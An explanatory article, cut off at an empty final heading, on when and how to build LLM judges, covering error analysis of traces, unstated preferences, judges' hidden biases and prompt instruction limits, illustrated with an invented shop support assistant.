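# Building LLM judges: when to start, how to analyse errors first, and how to find hidden preferences

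## What an LLM judge is and what "hidden preference" means

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether an AI system's output is good. Teams use judges when the output is free text and there is too much of it for people to read. The judge can be the same model that wrote the output, called again with different instructions.

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, itself a language model with a prompt, that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds and hands some of them over to human staff. The shop is invented, and so are all its numbers. A judge for its assistant could have this prompt:

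> Below are a shop's rules for handing a customer over to a human agent, followed by one conversation between a customer and the shop's assistant. Did the assistant hand the customer over whenever the rules require it? Judge nothing else. Explain your answer in one or two sentences, then write PASS or FAIL on the last line.

A program puts the rules and the trace into a prompt, sends it to the model and reads the last line of the reply. A trace is the full record of one interaction, from the customer's request through every step to the final response. Running the program on a thousand traces gives a thousand verdicts, which can be used to calculate a failure rate. Prompts used in practice tend to be longer. Hamel Husain, who advises companies on testing AI products, includes one in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. It was used to grade the database queries that an AI feature wrote for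 users of the software company Honeycomb, and it contained a description of the query language, guidelines and three worked examples, each with a critique and a verdict of good or bad.

A judge can give its verdict as a pass or fail, as a numeric score (say, from 1 to 5), or as a choice of the better of two answers to the same question. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* covers all three with two kinds of metric, one for single answers and one for pairs, since pass/fail is a score with two values. Choosing between answers works well for ranking a few systems, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), and the better of two answers may still be bad. Numeric scores don't require pairs, but Husain objects that nobody can say what makes an answer a 3 rather than a 4, so different graders use the scale differently.

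The name "LLM-as-a-judge" and the first systematic study of the method date from 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six chat models, and compared GPT-4's choices between the answers with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for first-turn questions were 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. The paper also identified several weaknesses in the judge, including a tendency to favour the first answer shown and longer answers, so concern about hidden preferences dates from the start of the method. By November 2026, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) could describe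 using LLMs instead of human raters to score model output as routine.

### Code checks, judges and people

Many questions about an AI system's output can be answered by a code check instead of a judge. A code check is an evaluator written in ordinary code, such as a length limit, a format test or a database query. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test for a support agent that must handle a frustrated customer's refund, and most of the test is code. One check queries the database to see whether the refund went through and the ticket is closed. Another confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. A language model grades only what code cannot assess, such as whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

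Code checks are fast, cheap and consistent, but they break when a good output takes a form the programmer did not foresee. An LLM judge can handle unforeseen wording, but it costs more per verdict and may give a different verdict on a second run. Its verdicts also have to be checked against some standard. The database provides one for the refund check, but empathy is a matter of opinion, so a judge of empathy is useful to the extent that it reproduces the opinion of someone the team trusts to decide, such as the head of customer support. Teams therefore measure a judge against human review, which is also the slow and expensive alternative to using one.

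### The advice to fix the prompt first

Husain teaches a course on evaluating AI products with Shreya Shankar, who has also published research on checking LLM judges against human preferences. In July 2025 they published a short answer to the question *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025). It opens, "Focus automated evaluators on failures that persist after fixing your prompts." The November 2026 version of their FAQ, *AI Evals*, repeats this advice word for word. They give it because a judge takes much more work than a prompt fix. By their estimate, a judge needs more than 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and domain experts, while adding a missing instruction takes a minute. They are much more relaxed about code checks, which they tell teams to try first. All of this advice assumes that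 a team has done error analysis, which means reading traces, noting what is wrong and counting the notes by kind of failure.

Husain and Shankar call their answers "sharp opinions about what works in most cases" and warn that they are not universal truths. The FAQ grew out of questions they received while teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and Husain's guide to judges draws on his work with over 30 companies. That is a good deal of experience, but neither text compares teams that repaired their prompts first with teams that went straight to a judge. People who sign up for a course or hire a consultant may also have messier prompts than average, which would make "fix the prompt" look like better advice than it is for everyone else. Still, the argument about saving effort doesn't depend on the sample, because if adding one sentence to the prompt removes a failure, a hundred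 labels spent on measuring that failure were wasted.

Anthropic's guide gives somewhat contrasting advice. It urges teams to write tests early because tests get harder to build the longer a team waits. But this advice covers tests of every kind, and the guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A team could do that with code checks and a person reading the results, without an LLM judge.

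### What the team wants and what the judge rewards

Husain and Shankar then write that many teams discover their model does not meet preferences "they never actually specified", such as short responses, specific formatting or step-by-step reasoning. These preferences are the team's. For example, the shop's support manager wants three-sentence replies, but nobody put this in the assistant's prompt. The assistant writes five paragraphs, and the manager calls it a failure. An unwritten preference, then, is something the team wants from the output but never stated in the prompt.

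Unwritten preferences often go unnoticed because models meet many of them without being told to. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1% of unspecified requirements by default, but that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse results when the model or prompt changed. The shop's assistant might keep its replies short for months, then start writing long ones when the shop upgrades the model.

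A separate research literature studies the preferences of LLM *judges*, meaning features that change a judge's verdict although its instructions do not ask for them. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compared the choices of OpenAI's gpt-5.1 with those of Reddit users on answers to questions about academic life. The Reddit users tended to favour concise, informal answers, while gpt-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones. People probably confuse the two kinds of preference because length, formatting and visible reasoning come up in discussions of both. But the FAQ's remark is not evidence that judges like long answers, and a study of judges cannot show what the shop's manager wants. The manager's wish belongs in the assistant's prompt, whereas a judge's preference for length calls for testing the judge, for instance on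 two answers with the same content but different lengths.

If a person's hidden preference is missing from the judge's prompt, the model's own hidden preference can take its place. Suppose the shop never writes down the manager's preference for three-sentence replies and builds a judge that asks only, "Was this reply helpful? Answer PASS or FAIL." The prompt doesn't specify whether the extra length of the five-paragraph reply helps or hurts, so the verdict depends on the model's leaning. If the model favors longer replies, the judge will pass the ones the manager dislikes, and the shop's failure rate will be misleadingly low.

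*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives direct evidence that judges fill gaps in this way. It uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner without stating the extra premise the choice required. In one experiment, judges compared answers on five yes-or-no criteria under an explicit rule that an answer wins only if it is at least as good as its rival on every criterion and better on at least one. If one answer is ahead on three criteria and the other on two, the rule supports no winner. Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, handled every clear win and every exact tie correctly, so they could apply the rule. Yet on 1,345 conflicting cases, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, in effect using a majority vote among the criteria that the rule did not allow. Reasoning did not fully prevent silent value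 completion. A frontier reasoning model, grading real response text under rubrics that left the trade-offs open, still gave verdicts without stating the trade-off behind them.

Vague words leave the same kind of gap as missing rules. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses rubrics built on terms like "objectivity" and "appropriate coverage", which mean different things in different political and theoretical traditions. The judge must settle on one reading, and its verdict then looks as if it followed directly from the rubric. The paper argues this point and doesn't measure it, but the same objection applies to "helpful" in the shop's prompt.

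One rough measure of the gap uses the judge's own scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) uses regression to estimate how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts is explained by its scores on the stated criteria. The share ranges from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper treats the unexplained remainder as implicit bias, which seems too strong, because a judge that was merely erratic would also leave a remainder. Even so, a judge is hardly applying the stated criteria if its scores on them explain only a tenth of the variation in its verdicts.

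Stating the criterion explicitly weakens a judge's hidden preference but does not always remove it. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 models an explicit criterion for choosing between two answers. The models could follow the criterion whichever answer it favoured, but they were consistently less accurate when it favoured the one most people would have rejected. The paper attributes this to crowd preferences that the models learned in training.

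### Counting a judge's mistakes

To find out whether any of this matters for a particular judge, someone has to grade the same traces by hand and compare the results. Suppose the shop's support manager reads 100 traces that the judge has also graded and finds 20 failures. All numbers here are invented.

| | Judge: FAIL | Judge: PASS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: failure present | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
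| Manager: good output | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good outputs that it passes, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The judge agrees with the manager on 88% of traces, but this figure can mislead, because a judge that passed everything would still agree on 80% while catching no failures. Its TPR would be 0% and its TNR 100%. Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1, combines both rates into one number. It is 0.70 for the judge in the table and 0 for the one that passes everything.

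"Positive" here means "failure present", as it does for a medical test. Husain and Shankar define it this way in their FAQ, and so does Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, because the judge is there to catch bad outputs. Other writers count a good output as the positive case, which swaps the two rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) take "correct" as positive in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Drupal's *Trusting your judges* defines TPR as the share of human passes that the judge also passes, though it cites Husain and Shankar as its guides. Husain's own material is inconsistent too. His *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* offers instruction files for AI coding tools, and the copy of its judge-validation file on SkillsMP computes TPR from the human passes.

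Under that convention, the judge in the table has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80%, although its verdicts are the same. A team following the advice to "put TPR first when a missed failure is costly" would then watch the wrong rate, because TNR is now the share of failures the judge catches. Drupal's rule works under either convention, since it asks for at least 0.90 on both rates. Youden's J does too, because it treats the two classes alike, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues point out in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025). Precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, changes with the convention. For the table, it is 16 of 24 (67%) if failures are positive and 72 of 76 (95%) if passes are.

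## Reading outputs and sorting the failures

A team that hasn't read its assistant's outputs can only guess which failures to measure. Error analysis replaces the guess with a count. As Husain and Shankar describe it in *AI Evals*, a team should:

1. Collect a varied pool of about 100 traces.
2. Have one domain expert read at least 30 of them without a model's help and write a free note on the first thing that went wrong in each.
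3. Group notes about the same problem into failure categories, meaning specific, named ways in which the system goes wrong.
4. Count the traces in each category.
5. Keep reading until new traces neither add a category nor change an existing one.

The terms for these steps come from grounded theory, a qualitative research method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. It builds categories from the material instead of testing a theory chosen beforehand. Writing free notes is called open coding (a "code" is a label for a piece of text), grouping them is axial coding, and the point where new material stops adding anything is theoretical saturation. The method has since spread to management, education and software engineering, and *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) uses it to classify the failures of AI research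 agents.

The notes should describe the problem as the user meets it. Finding the cause can wait until the team knows which problems matter, and Husain and Shankar have found that reviewers who postpone it write better notes and get through more traces. The expert stops at the first failure because an early mistake tends to cause later ones. If the assistant looks up the wrong order, what it then says about delivery will be wrong too. Problems that aren't the model's fault also count, since an assistant with no way to fetch a tracking link still leaves the customer without one. In an earlier guide, *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, Husain and Shankar (2025) also ask for a pass or fail with each note, and for enough detail that a new employee could follow it. They advise against writing detailed grading criteria first, because reviewers who work down a checklist overlook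 problems that aren't on it, and because reading outputs changes what people want from them, an effect called criteria drift.

Husain and Shankar want a single expert, a "benevolent dictator", to decide the labels so that a small team doesn't get stuck arguing over them. At the shop this would be the support manager. But using a single reader hides disagreement without removing it. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people separately labelled the same records of AI agents at work, using 17 error codes, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different manager might well produce different counts from the same traces. Organisations that serve several countries or fields may need several readers, who should label the same traces separately before discussing them.

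### The shop's hundred traces

Suppose the support manager reads 100 randomly chosen traces and sorts the notes into four categories. The notes and numbers are invented.

| Failure category | One of the manager's notes | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reply too long | "Customer asked whether the parcel had shipped. Five paragraphs before the yes." | 24 |
| Order link missing | "Says the order is on its way but gives no link to it." | 15 |
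| Missed hand-over to a human | "Customer asked twice for a person. The assistant kept answering." | 12 |
| Wrong date format | "Gives the delivery date month first. Our customers write the day first." | 5 |

The manager wrote one note per failing trace, so 56 traces have a failure and 44 have none. Because the manager stopped at the first failure, the table undercounts failures that come late in a conversation. A missed hand-over that follows an overlong reply is recorded only as an overlong reply, so there may be more than 12 missed hand-overs. Such overlaps can be very common. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) sorted the failures of twelve models across eleven languages, and 50.1% of those failures fell into more than one category. Husain and Shankar allow the expert to note every independent failure if time permits, which is worth doing when the counts will decide what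 the team fixes first.

Chance also affects the counts in a sample of 100. The 95% confidence interval for overlong replies is about 16% to 34% of all conversations, and for wrong dates it is about 2% to 11%. The manager can be confident that overlong replies are more common than wrong dates, but the gap between 15 missing links and 12 missed hand-overs is too small to show which is more common.

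How the expert groups the notes affects how useful the counts are. Husain and Shankar recommend fewer than ten categories. For a real assistant that handled enquiries about apartment leases, they counted the failures in each category with a spreadsheet pivot table, and the most frequent were conversation flow, hand-offs to humans and rescheduling. "Conversation flow" covered both missing context and awkward responses, which looks too broad to help a developer decide what to change. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures that went unnoticed in a working agent system, describes a more useful grouping, by the mechanism behind each failure. The system's operators had first sorted failures by the job or file where they occurred, but the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs, and one defence against it protected all of them. Sorting the shop's failures by topic would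 similarly scatter the 24 long replies over refunds, deliveries and returns. However, the operators already knew the causes because they worked from finished investigations. A manager who has only the traces must group by what visibly went wrong, and may have to regroup later.

### Choosing which traces to read

*AI Evals* lists five ways to pick traces, running from the most exploratory to the most targeted. Each has a blind spot:

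| Method | How it picks traces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gives every trace the same chance | Rare failures, if the batch is small |
| Clustering | Groups similar traces and takes some from each group | Differences that the grouping ignores |
| Extreme values | Takes the slowest traces, or those with the most tool calls | Failures in traces that look ordinary |
| Classification | Takes traces that a model or an existing check flags | Kinds of failure that nobody has described yet |
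| User feedback | Takes traces that users complained about | Problems that users don't report |

Husain and Shankar suggest exploring first, relying more on targeted methods as the team learns, and keeping some random traces in every batch. The random traces matter because the other signals mostly lead to failures that somebody has already noticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* reports this weakness in its own data, which included only failures with a completed investigation and so could not include any that were still silent. At the shop, a silent failure would be one where a customer never learns that the rules entitled them to a human agent, and so never complains.

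A varied pool helps a team find failures but distorts their counts. If the shop takes ten traces from each of ten clusters, a rare type of request gets as much weight as the most common one. After the first 30 traces, Husain and Shankar also have an agent search the pool for likely cases of failures already noted, which raises the counts of those failures. A team that wants to know how often a failure happens should count it in the random traces alone.

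When a new product has no traffic to sample, Husain and Shankar suggest synthetic requests, built from a few dimensions such as the type of issue, the customer's mood and whether the issue is new. Someone writes about 20 combinations by hand, and a model adds more. A separate prompt then turns each combination into a customer's message, which keeps the phrasing from becoming repetitive. The team runs the messages through the real system and reads the traces. Synthetic requests can expose failures, but they don't show how common those failures are, and they tend to miss the quirks of specialised fields such as law and medicine.

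### What a sample can reveal

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of all traces. A randomly chosen trace is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such traces are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the failure appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of traces with the failure | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
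| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

Thirty traces are enough to show most of the common failures, and 100 will almost certainly include any failure that affects 5% of conversations. A failure that affects 1% has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 100 traces. Seeing a failure once may not be enough either, since a reader can easily dismiss a single odd case. A 5% failure has only a 45% chance of appearing at least twice in 30 traces.

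By the same formula, if 30 random traces in a row show nothing new, unseen failures could still affect up to about 10% of traces in total (the value of *p* at which 30 such traces in a row have a 5% chance). After 100 such traces, the limit falls to about 3%. Saturation is therefore a reasonable point to stop looking for common failures, but it does little to rule out rare, serious ones. To find those, Husain and Shankar recommend searching for signals that tend to accompany them, such as repeated retries or a particular sequence of tool calls.

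### Letting a language model read the traces

An LLM could read all of the shop's traces overnight, but people disagree about whether it should do so before a person does. Husain and Shankar say it shouldn't, though they now let an agent do more of the work. In September 2025, their guide had the expert review each of about 100 interactions. By November 2026, they asked the expert to review 30 unaided, after which an agent proposes likely failures in the rest and the expert accepts or rejects each proposal. They keep the first pass human because an agent's early guesses can bias the expert, and because an agent may miss failures that take product knowledge to recognise. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), an answer from their FAQ, includes two hypothetical examples. In one, users keep complaining of "lag" but the model files the complaints under "performance issues",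 so nobody notices how many concern slow responses. In another, a model puts crashes after login and slow logins into one category, though they need different fixes.

In *Claude's new auto eval tool* (2026), Husain and Isaac Flath let an agent look for failures before they had read the traces themselves. They tried an Anthropic plugin for the coding agent Claude Code on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin suggested several possible failures and asked them to choose one to turn into an evaluator. It recommended the rules for transferring calls, but without having read the conversations, they couldn't tell whether that failure was real or worth the effort. Later it showed them total counts of its labels and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which nobody can tell from totals. Husain still says it found issues better than any other one-shot tool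 he has seen, including problems with human hand-offs and formatting. He mainly objects to the order of the work and the poor interface for reviewing it. This was one trial of one tool, and the tool's author told him he would change it.

Experiments give better evidence for the worry about bias. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from community discussions with themes from a fixed list. When they worked without suggestions, their majority vote matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. The suggestions saved no time. They also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Crowdworkers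 may be easier to sway than someone who knows the product.

A smaller study came closer to open coding and used experts. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to draw up topics from interviews about AI policy in India. The two who worked unaided settled on 27 topics, while the two who saw GPT-4's list of 22 settled on 12, mostly by merging or deleting the model's topics instead of adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which were not in GPT-4's list. With only two people on each side, personal habits could explain much of the difference. GPT-4 is also old, and a current model would probably miss fewer topics. But people anchor on suggestions, and a more convincing model could make this worse. Once the topics were fixed, the experts assigned them to new documents faster with GPT-4's help, at 225 words a minute instead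 of 96.

Other researchers have automated the whole job, partly because teams often skip manual analysis as too slow. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) have a model name the most important problem in each failed output. The model then takes the problems one at a time and either adds each to an existing category or opens a new one. As a test, the researchers wrote their own explanations of 297 failures from 12 datasets and had another model decide whether the explanations matched. GPT-4o's matched in 66% of cases, ranging from 19% on one dataset to 94% on another. Its groupings agreed much less with the human ones, with an adjusted Rand index (where 0 is a random grouping and 1 an identical one) of 0.14 on real failures and 0.73 on synthetic ones. The comparison used one annotator's grouping, so we can't tell from it how much better a second person would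 have done.

Some of the mistakes would matter to a product team. In one case, the question was ambiguous and both the output and the reference answer were right, but the model reported only that they differed. In another, the output stopped because it had reached a length limit, and the model labelled it incomplete. That was true, but a developer couldn't tell from that what to change. The method also had a reference answer for every output, while the shop's conversations have none.

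*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) works on a larger scale. ErrorMap uses a model to label the first major error in each wrong answer and then merge the labels into categories. From about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, it produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 categories that covers 95.2% of those failures. Most of the validation came from another LLM, which accepted about 91% of the explanations. It also preferred the assigned category to a random alternative 92% of the time, but that is an easy test because a random alternative will usually be plainly wrong. For GPT-4o's errors on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, ErrorMap's categories had roughly the same shares as those in an earlier manual analysis, though this doesn't show that the model and the people put the same errors in the same categories. The labels were also sensitive to the prompt's wording.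 When the researchers rephrased it and checked 100 cases by hand, a quarter had received a label for a different error.

OPPO's team brought people in at the second step. Five LLMs from different families did the open coding on about 1,000 reports by research agents, starting from example categories in earlier papers, and produced 51 concepts. Three experts helped reduce these to 14 categories over three rounds, each followed by about five hours of discussion. The team then coded 36 records from two agents it had held back, found no new category and declared saturation. By the formula above, finding nothing new in 36 random records still leaves room for unseen failures in about 8% of records. Human coders and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha (another measure corrected for chance) averaging 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for the other. But they were only sorting failures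 into three broad classes that already existed. Nobody did the open coding separately by hand, so it's unknown whether the five models missed something a person would have noticed.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) reports the strongest result for full automation. Its method, AdaMAST, builds failure categories from a system's own traces with no human labels. On TRAIL, a benchmark of agent traces with expert labels, those categories recovered the experts' labels better than the benchmark's own hand-made categories did. This is evidence against the idea that only people can find good categories, but the test covered only failures that experts had already recognised. The shop's manager objects to long replies because of how the shop wants to treat its customers, and a model can't find that reason in a trace if nobody wrote it down.

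LLMs do about as well as people at sorting failures into existing categories. In *AlphaDiana*, the average kappa between GPT-5.6-sol and the two human annotators was 0.54, slightly above the 0.47 between the humans, though the margins of error overlapped. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 between a person and an LLM on the names of failures, but treats them only as auxiliary evidence. Low agreement may result from the instructions the model was given. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, a model's kappa with human labels rose from 0.15 to 0.64 when the researchers gave it the human annotators' instructions word for word, close to the 0.66 between two rounds of human labelling. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts built the categories by hand until no new ones appeared, and an AI judge then applied them to 800 records.

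Having people check labels drafted by a model is a weaker safeguard than it looks. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding agents' failed runs, and two people reviewed every one, reaching kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. Schroeder and colleagues warn that reviewers who start from the same draft will agree partly because of the draft. Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence, because they can share a blind spot. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.82 between two models, on just 22 answers. Their tool proposes its labels after reading ten random runs, and a failure that affects 5% of runs has only a 40% chance of appearing in those ten.

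For most teams, the human first pass takes so little time that they can do it without settling the dispute. Husain and Shankar allow about half an hour for reading 20 to 50 outputs. The expert can read 30 traces and write notes while an agent reads the rest, as long as the expert doesn't see the agent's list until the notes are finished. The agent may find failures too rare to appear in the expert's 30 traces. A failure that occurs in one conversation out of a thousand would appear about ten times in 10,000 traces. Any failure on the expert's list that the agent missed would have gone uncounted if the agent had worked alone.

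## Preferences nobody wrote down, and fixing the prompt first

The shop's developer checks the assistant's prompt against the support manager's four failure categories. The prompt sets no limit on length, doesn't ask for order links and gives no date format. On hand-overs it has a single vague line, telling the assistant to pass customers to a human "when appropriate". A failure that occurs because the prompt never asked for the right behaviour is a specification gap. Husain and Shankar use a similar term in their course, the "Gulf of Specification". *How to think about evals* (2025), a set of notes on the course, describes it as the gulf between what a team intends and instructions precise enough for a model to follow.

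### Why people need to see outputs first

The manager could perhaps have written better instructions at the start, but evidence suggests this is harder than it sounds. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks for a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria, such as a word limit, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either in code or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match those marks. EvalGen then reports the share of bad outputs that the chosen checks catch and the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail.

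The researchers watched nine practitioners who had built products on language models use EvalGen. Each had up to 40 minutes to assemble checks for a prompt that told GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick up to three well-known entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The participants had 100 tweets to work with and thought aloud throughout.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading showed them what their criteria were. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, the prompt said not to extract hashtags as entities, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left out and another wanted it included without the symbol. Both got the same code check, which only looked for the "#" character. A third participant, who was unsure about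 the same rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues named this change in criteria during grading "criteria drift".

Some of the drift looks more like lowered standards than discovery. Two participants at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. The strict rule may have been a mistake, or they may have been getting used to a mediocre model. A team that relaxes a criterion should ask whether its customers would accept the looser version.

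The study is small, and its participants had volunteered in reply to a post about this problem. The paper argues that criteria may never settle completely because they depend on the outputs people see, but a 40-minute session is too short to show that. The hashtag example is convincing even without a large sample, because both participants had read the written rule and only discovered that they disagreed with its author or with each other when they had to decide about a specific output.

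Reading outputs can also reveal that a written requirement is wrong. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that follows company policy by escalating refunds to a human. The team may realise only after reading a few conversations that this process frustrates customers, and copying the policy into the prompt more carefully would not have prevented the problem.

### What happens to a requirement left out of the prompt

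Yang and colleagues measured how often a model meets requirements that its prompt doesn't state. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and drew up 20 plausible requirements for each. Some came from published prompts. A model proposed others by brainstorming or by examining the mistakes of smaller models, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three human annotators thought important. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A script or an LLM judge checked every output against all 20. A person agreed with the judges on 95.6% of a sample of about 1,100 verdicts.

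Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy on it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. The average conceals a wide spread, because models met many unstated requirements almost perfectly. The 41.1% that the models met by default are the cases in which at least 98% of outputs satisfied a requirement that the prompt didn't mention. The share depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

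| Kind of requirement | Met without being stated |
|---|---|
| Formatting | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Found by examining models' mistakes | 21.5% |

Models do well on formatting, probably because most users want the same things, such as a summary at the top, and developers train for them. The shop's day-first dates are also a formatting requirement, but a model is unlikely to guess them because they are a local preference. Conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller when the weather might spoil a planned activity, are much harder. Hand-over rules are conditional too, since they apply only in some conversations.

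The last two rows suggest that developers tend to write down the wrong requirements. Models would have met about two thirds of the requirements in existing prompts without being told, but only about a fifth of those found through models' mistakes. The method partly explains this gap, because a requirement could enter the second group only if smaller models had already broken it. But a team doing error analysis selects its requirements in the same way, so the result supports reading outputs before adding instructions.

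When Yang and colleagues moved prompts from one version of a model to the next, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. Updating GPT-4o from its May 2024 version to its August 2024 version made outputs 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

The exact percentages depend on which requirements the researchers happened to list. On two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met only 25.1% of unstated requirements by default. But the accuracy gap between stated and unstated requirements (83.6% against 59.5%) was about as large as on the earlier tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model, showed the same pattern.

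More recent models still miss things that users expect without asking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 tasks with hidden requirements. One task was to delete old documents to free up space, which a sensible person would understand to exclude active projects and files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the tasks. That figure isn't comparable with the 41.1% above, because the researchers discarded any task that all the frontier models they tried could pass. Their agents could also discover the hidden requirement by looking around, for example by checking whether a backup existed, whereas the shop's assistant couldn't tell from a question about a parcel that the manager wants three sentences. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) likewise found that the losses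 from underspecified prompts can "hardly be reduced without user knowledge". When users followed guidelines on what to include for a given task, performance rose by 15% to 82% on average.

### How many requirements a prompt can hold

Writing every preference into the prompt causes problems of its own. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted, and about 11% of all pairs interfered with each other noticeably. For instance, asking for explanations that a beginner could follow made models worse at describing error handling or dependencies. Accuracy on other requirements fell for no visible reason. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3% in the longer prompts.

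These are averages over single requirements, but a customer gets a whole reply, which has to meet all of them. If a model obeys each of *N* rules with probability *q*, independently of the others, it obeys all of them with probability *q*^*N*. At 98% per rule, that is 82% for ten rules and 45% for forty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that, in practice, success on all instructions at once fell much more than success on individual instructions as the number of instructions grew.

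Newer models can handle more rules, but there is still a limit. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules that code could check, such as a word count, a fixed closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
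|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

Multiplication explains only part of this decline. Under the formula above, Sonnet 5's result for ten rules implies 99.4% reliability per rule. If that had held at 40 rules, 77% of the essays would have been perfect instead of 24%. The extra rules were easier than the first five, so added difficulty can't explain the gap, and the rules seem to interfere with one another.

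The shop is adding only four rules, and they differ from those of a word game, so crowding poses little risk yet. Long conversations may be a bigger problem. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a test in which models had to follow constraints over 50 turns of dialogue. Even with a single constraint, accuracy fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last. This matters for hand-overs because a customer who needs a human has often been writing for a while.

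Teams with long prompts can leave out what the model does anyway. Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to choose which requirements to state, which improved accuracy by 3.8% with prompts more than 40% shorter. The developer Simon Willison reports that the team behind Claude Code recently cut its system prompt by 80%, and that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the newest models' results. He gives no measurements, but the advice fits the experiments. Leaving requirements out also creates a risk, since unstated requirements are the ones most likely to fail after an update. A team can reduce this risk by keeping a check for each instruction it removes. For example, if the shop's assistant always replies in the customer's language, the prompt needn't include that instruction, but a code check should still confirm the behaviour whenever the shop changes models.

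### Telling a gap from a generalization failure

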